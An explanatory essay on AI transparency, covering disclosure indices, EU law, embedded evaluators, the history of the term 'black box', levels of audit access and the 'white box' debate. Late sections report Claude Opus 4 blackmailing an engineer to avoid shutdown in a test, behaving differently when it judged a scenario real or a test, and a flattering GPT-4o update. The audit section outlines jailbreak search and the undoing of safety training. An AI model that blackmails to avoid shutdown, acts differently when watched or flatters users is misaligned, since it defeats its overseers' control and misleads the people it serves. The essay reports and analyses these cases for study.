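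Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

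### What a high score does not show

A company can score well on the index without behaving well, because the index gives a point for publishing the results of a risk evaluation, whether they are good or bad. The team checks that an answer is specific enough but usually can't check that it is true. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how openly companies document changes to their models, similarly states that a low score shows a lack of public evidence and does not show misconduct.

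A company can earn a point in the index without the public learning the fact in question. If the company lacks the information, it gets the point for saying so and naming whoever has it. The company Writer received every point for data about how customers use its model, in a year when no company published detailed figures on the amount of use. The rule is fair to a company whose customers run the model themselves, but Writer's 100% is misleading on its own.

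All questions also count equally, so publishing terms of use is worth the same one point as disclosing how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. Every company got the first point and none got the second, although a company's test results mean little without that disclosure.

Releasing a model's weights also earns only one point. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models and scored 32 and 26, while Writer keeps its weights private and scored 72. The index calls access to weights "openness" and uses "transparency" only for public information, which is close to the disclosure sense. Someone who wants to run experiments on a model would do better with DeepSeek's than with Writer's, because DeepSeek's weights can be downloaded.

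Public information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that wrote no report, the team searched by hand and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed on 13 questions per company. Most customers will miss more than these specialists did.

*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models that German public bodies might use, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 64%. Apertus, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90%. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models and two of Meta's scored 74%, about twice either company's score on the index. Neither result is wrong, because the models and questions were different, but a company can advertise whichever score is higher.

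### Explanations from the organisation under scrutiny

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and officials wrongly accused families of fraud. Some went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

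Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, cite this case to show why it matters when nobody can inspect such a system. They mainly argue that European law has begun to replace visibility with explanation. They say an organisation can be open in two ways. It can release original material, such as documents or datasets, and let others draw their own conclusions, or it can keep the material and describe it. If it only describes the material, the organisation controls the account and outsiders can't check it.

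Busuioc and colleagues trace the change to a common argument about AI. People who see inside a neural network may still not understand it, so critics conclude that disclosure is pointless and that companies should provide explanations instead. Post-hoc methods seem to solve the problem, because a company can use them to explain its model's decisions while keeping the model secret. But the company also builds the explanation and has a strong interest in its content. Busuioc and colleagues add that a model should not be hidden from everyone just because it is hard to understand. Journalists and researchers have exposed unfair algorithms on behalf of people who could not have analysed them, often by reconstructing secret models from the outside.

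Article 13 of the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. A provider could comply by releasing details of the decision logic, but it could also comply by supplying instructions and some accuracy figures that revealed almost nothing about how the system worked. The draft also created a public database of high-risk systems, and providers would write the entries themselves.

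Most of this criticism still applies to the final law. Article 13 kept its basic form, so the employer in the earlier example will rely on instructions written by the software's maker. The final Act did add a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems. An applicant rejected because of the ranking can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. This is a real gain, but the explanation comes from the same employer the applicant is complaining about.

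Regulators, at least, can check these accounts, so the claim that nobody can is less convincing. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office can inspect companies' premises, bring in independent experts and order companies to give it access to systems it supervises directly. A company that gives it false information risks a fine. Busuioc and colleagues acknowledge that the draft contained deeper duties towards authorities, but they object that strict secrecy rules cover what the authorities learn, so the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company.

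### Who gains from each definition

Söderlund's thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), compares the access to information that individuals and regulators have under three EU laws: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. It finds that individuals have some rights to information but can't, on their own, use them to make AI systems lawful and safe, while regulators can get far more information. Söderlund therefore concludes that transparency towards regulators matters most, although whether it works will depend on their independence, resources and willingness to use their powers.

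The childcare case supports part of this conclusion, because only someone with data on thousands of cases could show that the algorithm flagged certain groups more often. But the state itself ran the system, and a regulator may be slow to investigate another part of government. When that happens, journalists and members of parliament need information of their own.

Söderlund analyses transparency as a goal in itself, an ideal of government and a practical legal tool, but also as a "floating signifier", a term with no fixed meaning that people use however suits them. Busuioc and colleagues use the same phrase. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, ask who benefits from each meaning. Citizens' groups can appeal to a democratic tradition of public scrutiny of the state. An early landmark was a 1766 Swedish law that gave people access to government documents. Companies can appeal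 to an economic tradition of open markets and use it to argue against regulation. Developers can appeal to the openness of the free software movement, which helps them build new products faster.

Aula and Erkkilä worry most about a newer, technical meaning, in which transparency is a property of models to be improved with better methods of explanation. Using the word this way turns a political dispute into an engineering problem. If a city's benefits system is unfair, engineers may spend years explaining its individual decisions while nobody asks why the city bought it, which company profits from it or who can switch it off. The technical work can still help the people affected, for example by revealing that the system penalises those who move house, but it doesn't give them the power to change the system.

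Aula and Erkkilä point out that governments sometimes want transparency so that they can hold companies responsible, and sometimes so that people will trust AI and use it more. These aims can conflict, because a full account of a system's failures helps a court but may put customers off. An official whose job is to encourage the use of AI therefore has a reason to prefer a reassuring summary.

### Why different audiences need different explanations

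An explanation can be more useful than the original documents. An applicant who receives a million lines of logs has more information than one who receives a one-page explanation, but will probably understand less. Aula and Erkkilä cite an experiment in which explaining an algorithm's decision raised people's trust more than making the algorithm accessible to experts did.

That experiment only modestly supports explanations, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Busuioc and colleagues give an example of the argument serving an institution's own interests. The European Central Bank said that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and used this to justify offering its own interpretation instead of the documents people had asked for.

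The better argument for tailored explanations is that people have different decisions to make. The applicant needs to know the main reason for the ranking and how to appeal. The employer needs to know when the software is unreliable. An equality regulator needs thousands of rankings and a way to run the software on invented applicants. Smith and colleagues designed their survey around such differences. They asked builders to imagine choosing a model for a new chatbot and to rank how useful it would be to know about its training data, its limits and how its results compared with those of other models. They asked the policy group to imagine using an AI system to prepare a briefing on transparency rules.

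The employer can give the applicant a one-page explanation and still give the regulator the records behind it. The regulator can then check whether the page is accurate, which gives the employer a reason to write it honestly. Busuioc and colleagues' objection is strongest when no one outside the company gets more than an explanation.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Two AI companies have recently started to disclose more to a few outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within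 a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

These arrangements partly address the complaint that companies write their own reports, because someone outside the company sees the evidence and writes the account. METR's staff may notice a problem that Anthropic would have left out of a system card. The comparison with bank examiners is limited, however, because examiners work for a public authority and a bank can't refuse them, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators.

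The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some of this control is reasonable, since a report describing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. But a reader of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passage contained a trade secret or something that would embarrass the company, and has to rely on the evaluators to object if a company goes too far.

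Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information in private, and argues that this cannot replace public transparency. Examples of private disclosure include SB 53's confidential incident reports and the technical documentation that the AI Act reserves for regulators. The embedded evaluators are a mixed case, because only a few people see the evidence but the public can read the conclusions. How useful those conclusions are will depend partly on how long they are delayed, since AI companies release new models every few months and a warning that arrives after a model has been replaced is too late for the people who relied on it.

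## What "black box" means in engineering, sociology, law and machine learning

Auditors say an evaluator has black-box access when they can only send prompts to a model and read its replies. This is a handicap for the evaluator, but the engineers who introduced the term "black box" used it neutrally, for a device that they could use or study without opening it.

### Studying a sealed device from the outside

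By the 1920s, some electrical engineers described circuits only by the voltages and currents at their terminals. The name "black box" caught on during the Second World War, when engineers working on radar built amplifiers and filters into black-speckled cases. Someone assembling a radar set had to know what an amplifier did to a signal, but not how it was wired. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, took the term from these engineers and used it in several ways, according to *Building the Black Box* (2020), a history that draws on their personal writings and publications.

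Principia Cybernetica Web's *Black Box Method* describes a way to study a complex object without knowing or assuming anything about its internal structure. The investigator looks for rules that link inputs to outputs, or builds a model that behaves roughly like the object. A linguist has to work this way, for example, when they can't use what biologists know about brain tissue to explain how people produce sentences.

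The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the procedure for studying a black box in a 1956 textbook. One of his examples was a faulty bomb-sight that was secret and sealed. Somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. The investigator first chooses which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, then keeps a timed record of both. Ashby thought that an investigator who knows nothing about the box might as well choose the inputs by throwing a die. The investigator then checks whether the same input, given when the box is in the same visible state, always has the same result. If it does, the investigator can write a rule to predict what the box will do.

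Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp lights at every third press. Six presses produce the sequence off, off, on, off, off, on. Pressing the button while the lamp is off sometimes lights it and sometimes doesn't, so an investigator can't predict the result from the lamp's current state alone. Ashby recommended adding variables until the results become consistent or, failing that, looking for regular averages. Here the investigator could add the number of presses since the lamp last lit, and would find that the third press always lights it.

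Someone who could see a counting wheel inside the box would say that the lamp depends on the wheel's present position, while someone who could see only the outside might say that the box remembers earlier presses. Ashby used a similar case to show that two observers can describe one mechanism differently because they see different amounts of it. Similarly, people who test a chatbot without knowing that it keeps notes on earlier chats may get two different answers to the same question and see no reason for the difference.

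Even a perfect record doesn't identify the mechanism. The box with the lamp might contain a toothed wheel, a set of relays or a computer chip. Ashby cited Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many networks of switches can produce any given behaviour. The record may also be too short to reveal a difference in behaviour, as with the two small networks whose outputs matched on every input of 0s and 1s. Some tests can happen only once. Ashby's example was a new type of enemy mine that explodes while somebody is investigating it.

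In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined a black box as a device that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure the investigator doesn't necessarily know. A white box is a device built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener explained how to build a working copy of a black box by combining white boxes. The investigator feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, then multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the result over time. Each average is how much that white box should contribute to the copy.

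The method works because the engineer designs the white boxes so that, for this noise, the product of any two different outputs averages 0 and the square of each output averages 1. Suppose the black box's output is always 3A + 2B, where A and B are the outputs of two white boxes. Multiplying it by A gives 3A² + 2AB, which averages 3. Multiplying it by B gives 3AB + 2B², which averages 2. The engineer then adds 3A and 2B to get a system that behaves like the black box, although the two internal structures "may be vastly different".

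LIME also fits a simple structure, a small linear model, to a black box's outputs. Wiener wanted to reproduce a black box's behaviour, so it did not matter if his copy worked differently inside. That difference matters much more to a doctor who wants to know how a model reached its diagnosis.

Bunge's *A General Black Box Theory* (1963) presents a mathematical version of the approach that applies to physical, biological and social systems. One example is a box that amplifies its input. Bunge developed the theory to show what this kind of approach can and can't do, and called it "superficial" because it leaves out the structure of the box and the nature of its inputs and outputs.

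Ashby went further and argued that all real objects are black boxes. Cyclists can see how the pedals connect to the wheel but not the forces that hold the metal together, and a child can learn to ride without knowing about those forces. If Ashby is right, calling a neural network a black box is no criticism, since a bicycle is one too. But physicists can explain the forces in the metal, while nobody can yet fully explain how a large network produces its answers.

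### Devices that work too well to be noticed

The French sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" to describe how, when a machine works reliably, people pay attention only to its inputs and outputs and forget the work that went into making it. The same happens to a scientific result once scientists stop arguing about it. One of Latour's examples is an overhead projector, which a lecturer hardly notices until it breaks down. When repairers take it apart, what had seemed a single object turns out to be many, each with its own makers and history.

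A device can become a black box in Latour's sense even if its design is public and easy to understand. The Macintosh users who called their computers transparent meant that they didn't have to think about what was inside. Latour could have called them black boxes for the same reason. So the invisibility sense of "transparent" and Latour's sense of "black box" mean nearly the same thing, although people usually treat the two terms as opposites.

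Sociologists who open a black box look for people and organisations as well as parts. A mechanic who opens an electric car finds a battery and a motor, but a sociologist also asks about the carmaker and the lithium mines. Anthropic's customers had a similar experience after the routing fault of August 2025, when the company explained the fault by describing chips and servers that most of them had probably never thought about.

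### Recorders and secret systems

In a 2015 book about secret algorithms, the American law professor Frank Pasquale used "black box" to mean both a device that records what happens, like the recorder on an aircraft, and a system whose workings are secret. He argued that people meet both every day, because companies and governments record what people do and then use the records in ways those people can't see. He compared this to a one-way mirror.

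Pasquale concentrated on finance, search engines and reputation, including credit scores and the files that data brokers compile. In one case from the book, supporters of the Occupy Wall Street protests noticed in 2011 that their hashtags were missing from Twitter's list of trending topics and accused the company of censorship. Twitter replied that the list depended on how quickly a topic was growing, not on how popular it was. The explanation was plausible, but people who could see only the posts and the list had no good way to check it.

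Pasquale's complaint in *The Black Box Society* is about who can see whom. Even a simple lending formula is a black box to the borrower if the lender keeps it secret. The law protects much of this secrecy, so lawmakers could reduce it. Pasquale wants people to be able to inspect and correct the data that companies hold about them. He treats the depth, scope and timing of disclosure as matters of degree, and doesn't ask for everything to be public.

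Aircraft flight recorders are called black boxes, though most are bright orange so that searchers can find them in the wreckage. They keep a record that investigators use to reconstruct what happened. People who call an algorithm a black box rarely mean that it keeps such a record.

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and other autonomous systems with an "ethical black box". Like a flight recorder, it would continuously store data from the robot's sensors and relevant details of its internal state. They argued that without such a record, investigators may be unable to find out why a robot caused an accident, or who was responsible.

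Such a record would serve the same purpose for a robot as logs do for a self-driving car. If a delivery robot knocked someone over because its software mistook the person for a shadow, investigators could find the mistake in the record but probably not the reason for it, so they would also need the version of the model the robot was using that day. A robot that records continuously also records everyone it passes, a drawback that fits Pasquale's first sense of "black box".

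### Levels of access in software testing and AI audits

Software testers often treat a program as a black box by choice. To test a pensions program, they can enter salaries and dates of birth and compare the results with the correct pensions, without reading the code. The same team can also do white-box testing, in which they use the code, for example to make sure their tests cover every rule.

The developer of an AI model usually decides how much of it an outside auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access.

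| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Poor test results, and harmful outputs that turn up through trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Signs that a change of wording is bringing a failure closer |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any test on the model through the developer's computers, without copying the weights | The same faults as with white-box access |
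| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Failures that trial and error would miss, hidden abilities, and causes inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Faults in the data or methods, and clues about what to test |

Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale, because an auditor could have all the documents and training data without being able to query the model.

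Auditors with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't prove that there are no others, however many questions they ask. They also can't study a filter separately from the model, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault.

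Grey-box access helps an auditor search for wordings that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses such a request, and a new wording raises the probability that it will comply from 1% to 4%. An auditor who sees only the replies will probably see two refusals, but one who also sees the probabilities will know that the new wording is worth pursuing.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful output, then repeat the calculation on the changed input. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of it. Black-box testers sometimes use the results too. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used openly available models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private.

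Auditors can also use a model's internal activity to check for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose they worry that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, they can only compare its answers, but white-box access also lets them train small programs to predict a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If such programs fail, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander to users in this way. Success would be harder to interpret, since the model might encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

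Further training can uncover abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models by training them further on a small number of harmful examples. This matters most for models that people can download or retrain, or whose weights might leak.

Problems with the data or methods used to build a model may be easier to find by examining them directly than by examining the model. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came mostly from one social group, an auditor who knows this can test for that group's biases. Audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful material and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

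In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for source code, but it doesn't justify denying auditors access to the weights, which allow tests that nobody can run from outside.

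The risk that weights or trade secrets will leak is a better reason for companies to refuse. De facto white-box access is meant to reduce that risk. Auditors might write their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. The developer would still have to check what the tests return, because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries.

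The argument for white-box access is convincing for finding faults but less so for showing that a model is safe, because researchers can still explain only part of what a large model does. In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box, as far as the public knew. Two auditors can honestly report finding no serious problems after inspections of very different depth, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used.

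### Models that nobody can follow

In machine learning, "black box" usually means a model too complicated for people to follow. By this usage, anyone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 has white-box access to a black-box model. R1 isn't a white box by Wiener's definition either, because nobody planned how its weights would produce its answers. A borrower whose lender uses a short secret formula, on the other hand, has only black-box access to a model that most people could understand. Rudin applies the term both to models too complicated to understand and to models their owners keep secret.

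In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and the nature of learned models. All three can be present when a bank uses a model to help it refuse loans.

When a bank keeps its model secret, an applicant cannot see it. The bank could publish the model, or a regulator could order the bank to show it to an auditor. Teaching the applicant to program would not help, because the applicant would still have no access to the model.

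Even if the bank publishes the model, most applicants won't be able to read it. Better technical education would help in the long run. In the meantime, a journalist or consumer group with the right skills could examine the model on everyone's behalf. This works only if a skilled reader can understand the model.

Even a skilled reader may not be able to understand the model itself. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between how a learned model uses large amounts of data and how people reason. Burrell gives the example of a spam filter that adds up weights for the words in an email. A person recognises a scam by its story, such as a stranger who offers a fortune in return for a small payment, but the filter may give most weight to ordinary words that happen to be common in spam. The bank could respond without anyone having to understand the original model. It could use a simpler model, if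 one predicts well enough, or test the results, for example by checking whether similar applicants from different neighbourhoods get the same decisions.

The order in which people tackle these problems can matter, because until an outsider gets access, the bank can describe a simple model as too complex to explain and nobody else can check.

| Use of "black box" | What is hidden | From whom | Can anyone open it? |
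|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | The mechanism | The investigator | Sometimes, but the method doesn't require it |
| Latour's sociology | The parts of a working device and the people behind it | Users, and often experts too | Yes, and a breakdown often forces people to |
| Pasquale's account of secret algorithms | The data and rules that companies use to judge people | The people they judge | Yes, if the company agrees or the law requires it |
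| Flight recorder | The recorded data, until investigators read it | Most people other than investigators | Yes, investigators open it after an accident |
| Software testing | The source code | The tester, usually by choice | Yes |
| AI audits | The weights and internal activity | The auditor | Yes, if the developer allows it |
| Machine learning | How the weights produce the outputs | Everyone, including the developer | Only partly, with current methods |

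## Objections to calling AI systems black boxes, and the replies

Some researchers object to calling a neural network a black box because its developers can read and change every number in it. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, introduced this "white box argument" in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay opposing a government halt to AI development. Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope relied on it heavily in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1%.

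### Whether full access to the weights makes a white box

Belrose and Pope call a neural network a white box because developers can observe and modify everything in it, and an algorithm can calculate which connections to change to get the behaviour developers want. They call the brain a black box because people cannot do this with it. Parents and teachers can influence a child only through rewards, punishments and examples, and children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them.

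Developers call the method gradient descent, and Network A, the tiny network from earlier, can show how it works. Its output is h1 − 2·h2. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 0. Suppose a developer wants an output of 1 in that case and lets the software change only the two output weights. Adding a small amount to the weight on h1 raises the output by twice that amount, because h1 is 2. Adding the same amount to the weight on h2 raises the output by only that amount, because h2 is 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it might add 0.4 to the weight on h1 and 0.2 to the weight on h2. The output is then 1.4 × 2 − 1.8 × 1 = 1.

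The software did this without any description of what the network computes, but it also changed an output the developer hadn't asked about. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, the output is now 1.4 instead of 1. Further training on all four pairs of 0s and 1s would correct this fault, and the output weights would settle at 1 and −1. Training can correct it only because the four pairs include the inputs that produce it.

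Critics replied that a billion unlabelled numbers are not knowledge. One of them imagined handing a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, the form of a program that a computer runs, without the programmers' notes. The engineer could read every bit and run the program one step at a time, but would probably still say it was closer to a black box than a white one. Belrose answered that weights are more useful than compiled code, because a developer can fine-tune them to do something new without first working out what they mean. The critic thought this confused being easy to adjust with being easy to understand. A box with knobs on the outside can be easy to adjust and still be a black box. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, even though its workings take about 30 seconds to explain.

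Pope defended the argument differently when another critic complained that interpretability research was too slow to close the gap between having the weights and understanding them. Pope replied that the white-box argument was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with that research. Software that can calculate the effect of each weight controls a model better than software that can only try things and observe the result, even if the person using it has no idea how the model works.

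Pope's reply makes the argument more defensible but narrower. It covers only developers' white-box access, which nobody disputes, and doesn't address understanding. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes wants people to drop both "black box" and "white box", and offers two facts he thinks everyone can accept. First, explaining why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades, whereas an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it pitches left in low air pressure. Second, developers can view all of a model's weights and activity and use gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

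The estimate of "decades" now looks too pessimistic for some questions of this kind. Anthropic's researchers have since traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin", though their method worked on only a minority of the prompts they tried.

A harder disagreement is about how much optimisation can do to make AI systems safe. Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because training could use the same parts of the network to improve the model's performance. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose doubts that the comparison helps, seeing no reason to expect the brain's reward system to remove every such desire.

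In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is an advantage people don't have with other humans, but he was more worried about what developers optimise for. If people rate a model's answers, training favours answers that look good to them, and a capable model might learn to get the thumbs-up button pressed instead of making anyone happy. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a mild case of this. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. It had complete access to the weights, and gradient descent worked as intended, but OpenAI withdrew the resulting model within days.

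### Whether the label excuses the people who build AI

In "The Fallacy of Inscrutability" (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that people build and run software for a purpose and can always understand it at some level, whether through its design and goals or through its inputs, outputs and effects. He was responding to the idea that it seems harder to blame anyone for what a system does if nobody can understand it. He also argued that organisations make systems opaque by using their power over what others may see, and that a preoccupation with a system's inner workings distracts from that power.

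The hiring software from the earlier example illustrates Kroll's point. Its supplier decided what counts as a good applicant, which past decisions to train on, and that the software was accurate enough to sell. The supplier can explain these decisions without tracing any of the model's weights, and it can measure how often the software ranks older applicants last. If it never measured that, it chose not to. Kroll concluded that policymakers should reject the idea that some systems are bound to be inscrutable, and should demand evidence that a system is fit for its use.

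Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a similar complaint about chatbots. Salvaggio accepts that the way a network's weights produce its text is a real black box. But companies also keep quiet about their training data, their hidden prompts, and their rules for altering a user's text or the model's reply. Salvaggio calls this "just a policy decision" rather than a black box, because people at the company chose these things and could describe them.

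Salvaggio's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. According to Salvaggio, a line in Grok's system prompt set it apart by telling it to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of others' opinions.) That plain English instruction explained Grok's contrary tone, which a user could have spent years trying to explain by searching the model's weights.

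Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, nevertheless wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not understand their models and that outsiders are right to be alarmed. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Aspirin is a partial precedent, since doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But chemists could describe the whole molecule, and a drug has far fewer possible effects than a general-purpose model has possible outputs.

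Salvaggio thinks that Amodei's statement is accurate in context but that the industry also uses the idea of a black box to make its products seem mysterious. Salvaggio argues that without that awe, a product its makers can't control would just look shoddy. The accusation has some force, since companies that sell AI benefit when people think it is powerful. But people who want AI regulated use the phrase too. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, an essay for campaigners, recommends "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a public message on the grounds that it will increase concern. Since the phrase serves both sides' interests, it needs support that doesn't depend on their motives, and researchers who work on the problem broadly agree with Amodei.

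Kroll's argument needs amending for large language models. Kroll wrote that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but nobody can yet do this for more than parts of a large network. Studying inputs and outputs also gives an incomplete understanding, because developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do. But developers are responsible for releasing a model whether or not they understand it. A company that says nobody knows how its model works has still decided to sell it, and its customers can reasonably ask what evidence it based that decision on.

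### Salvaggio's account of what language models can do

Salvaggio also argues that language models are less mysterious than the industry suggests. Salvaggio writes that the models associate words in a vast mathematical space, and that whatever appears most often in their training data appears most often in their text. Salvaggio adds that engineers can't edit the models, and that the models can't reason their way to an ethical response.

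The claim about frequency is roughly right for a model that has only learned to predict text, but it explains little about how models solve new problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, calculated the sum of 36 and 59 rather than just producing the most common phrase. A month after Salvaggio's article, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models have since proved previously unproved theorems, so the proofs can't have been in their training data.

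Engineers can also edit some of a model's internal activity. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, a research lab. Many models at the time wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers looked at which parts of a small Llama model were most active as it answered, and found some associated with the attacks of 11 September, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

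The site If Anyone Builds It, by campaigners who think advanced AI could kill everyone, tells this story with admiration, but it also points out that anyone could have fixed such a fault in a five-line program without months of research. Salvaggio is therefore right that engineers lack precise control over a model, though "uneditable" is too strong.

The claim about ethics concerns a test that made headlines in May 2025. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Salvaggio says that the researchers had left it only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it wrote what suited the scenario, as it would if asked for a story. In another test, Claude reported a fictional drug company for fraud after the prompt told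 it to "act boldly" in service of its values. Salvaggio says Claude was following its prompt in both tests.

Salvaggio is right to warn against reading a conscience into these results, and the blackmail test was contrived. But *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up study Anthropic published in June 2025, is hard to reconcile with the comparison to storytelling. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it described the situation as a test. A model that treated every scenario as fiction would have no obvious reason to behave so differently. Written reasoning is doubtful evidence of what a model computes, so this doesn't establish what caused the difference. But "it followed the prompt" is an incomplete explanation, since the prompt was the same in both groups of runs.

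None of this affects Salvaggio's distinction between secrets and things nobody knows, because xAI could publish Grok's instructions whether or not the model can reason.

### The people and institutions around an algorithm

In "Neither Black nor Box" (2016), the media scholar Taina Bucher objects to the word "box" because it suggests one object with clear edges. A social network may run several versions of its ranking software at once and revise them constantly, so there may be no single algorithm to examine. Bucher also denies that such systems are completely unknowable. Researchers who can't see the code can vary the inputs and compare the results, or ask people about their experiences with the software.

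Bucher took the second approach with 25 Facebook users. Some of them timed or worded their posts to suit what they thought the algorithm favoured. Even if their theories were wrong, they changed what these users posted and therefore what the algorithm ranked, which someone who had only the code would have missed.

For a study published in 2017, the sociologist Angèle Christin observed how people used algorithms at work in online newsrooms and American criminal courts. The newsroom software showed journalists how many people were reading each article, and the court software estimated defendants' risk of reoffending. Managers in both places had high hopes for these tools, but many of the journalists and legal professionals were slow to use them, gamed the numbers or openly criticised the software. In "The Ethnographer and the Algorithm" (2020), Christin recommended studying how software, people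 and institutions change one another.

Suppose an auditor obtains the whole formula that COMPAS uses to score defendants' risk and finds that it exaggerates the risk for young people. This fault has no effect when a judge never looks at the score, but it may add months to a sentence when a judge always follows it. The auditor can learn how judges use the score only by going to court or studying the sentences.

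A defender of the term "black box" can reply that some AI systems have clear boundaries. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are a fixed set of files, and how they produce an answer is a definite question that interviews with users will not settle. If the system were widened to include everyone who touches it, hardly anything would count as transparent. Where to look for an explanation depends on the fault. The problems behind the 2026 complaints about Claude Code came from settings and instructions around an unchanged model, as Bucher might have expected. Researchers learned that Claude 3.5 Haiku had given a false account of how it added two numbers only because they looked inside the model.

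### Opacity that depends on the observer

Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, two computer scientists, reject the division of systems into black boxes and transparent ones. In "Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder" (2021), they argue that understanding comes in degrees and depends on what a person already knows. They summarise their view in a formula:

```
Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)
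```

People explain a system by reasoning from what they can see of it and what they already know. Suppose a hospital's software flags patients whose "eGFR is below 30". A kidney specialist understands the rule at once, but a patient may learn nothing from it until somebody explains that eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. The explanation makes the rule clearer to the patient without changing the software.

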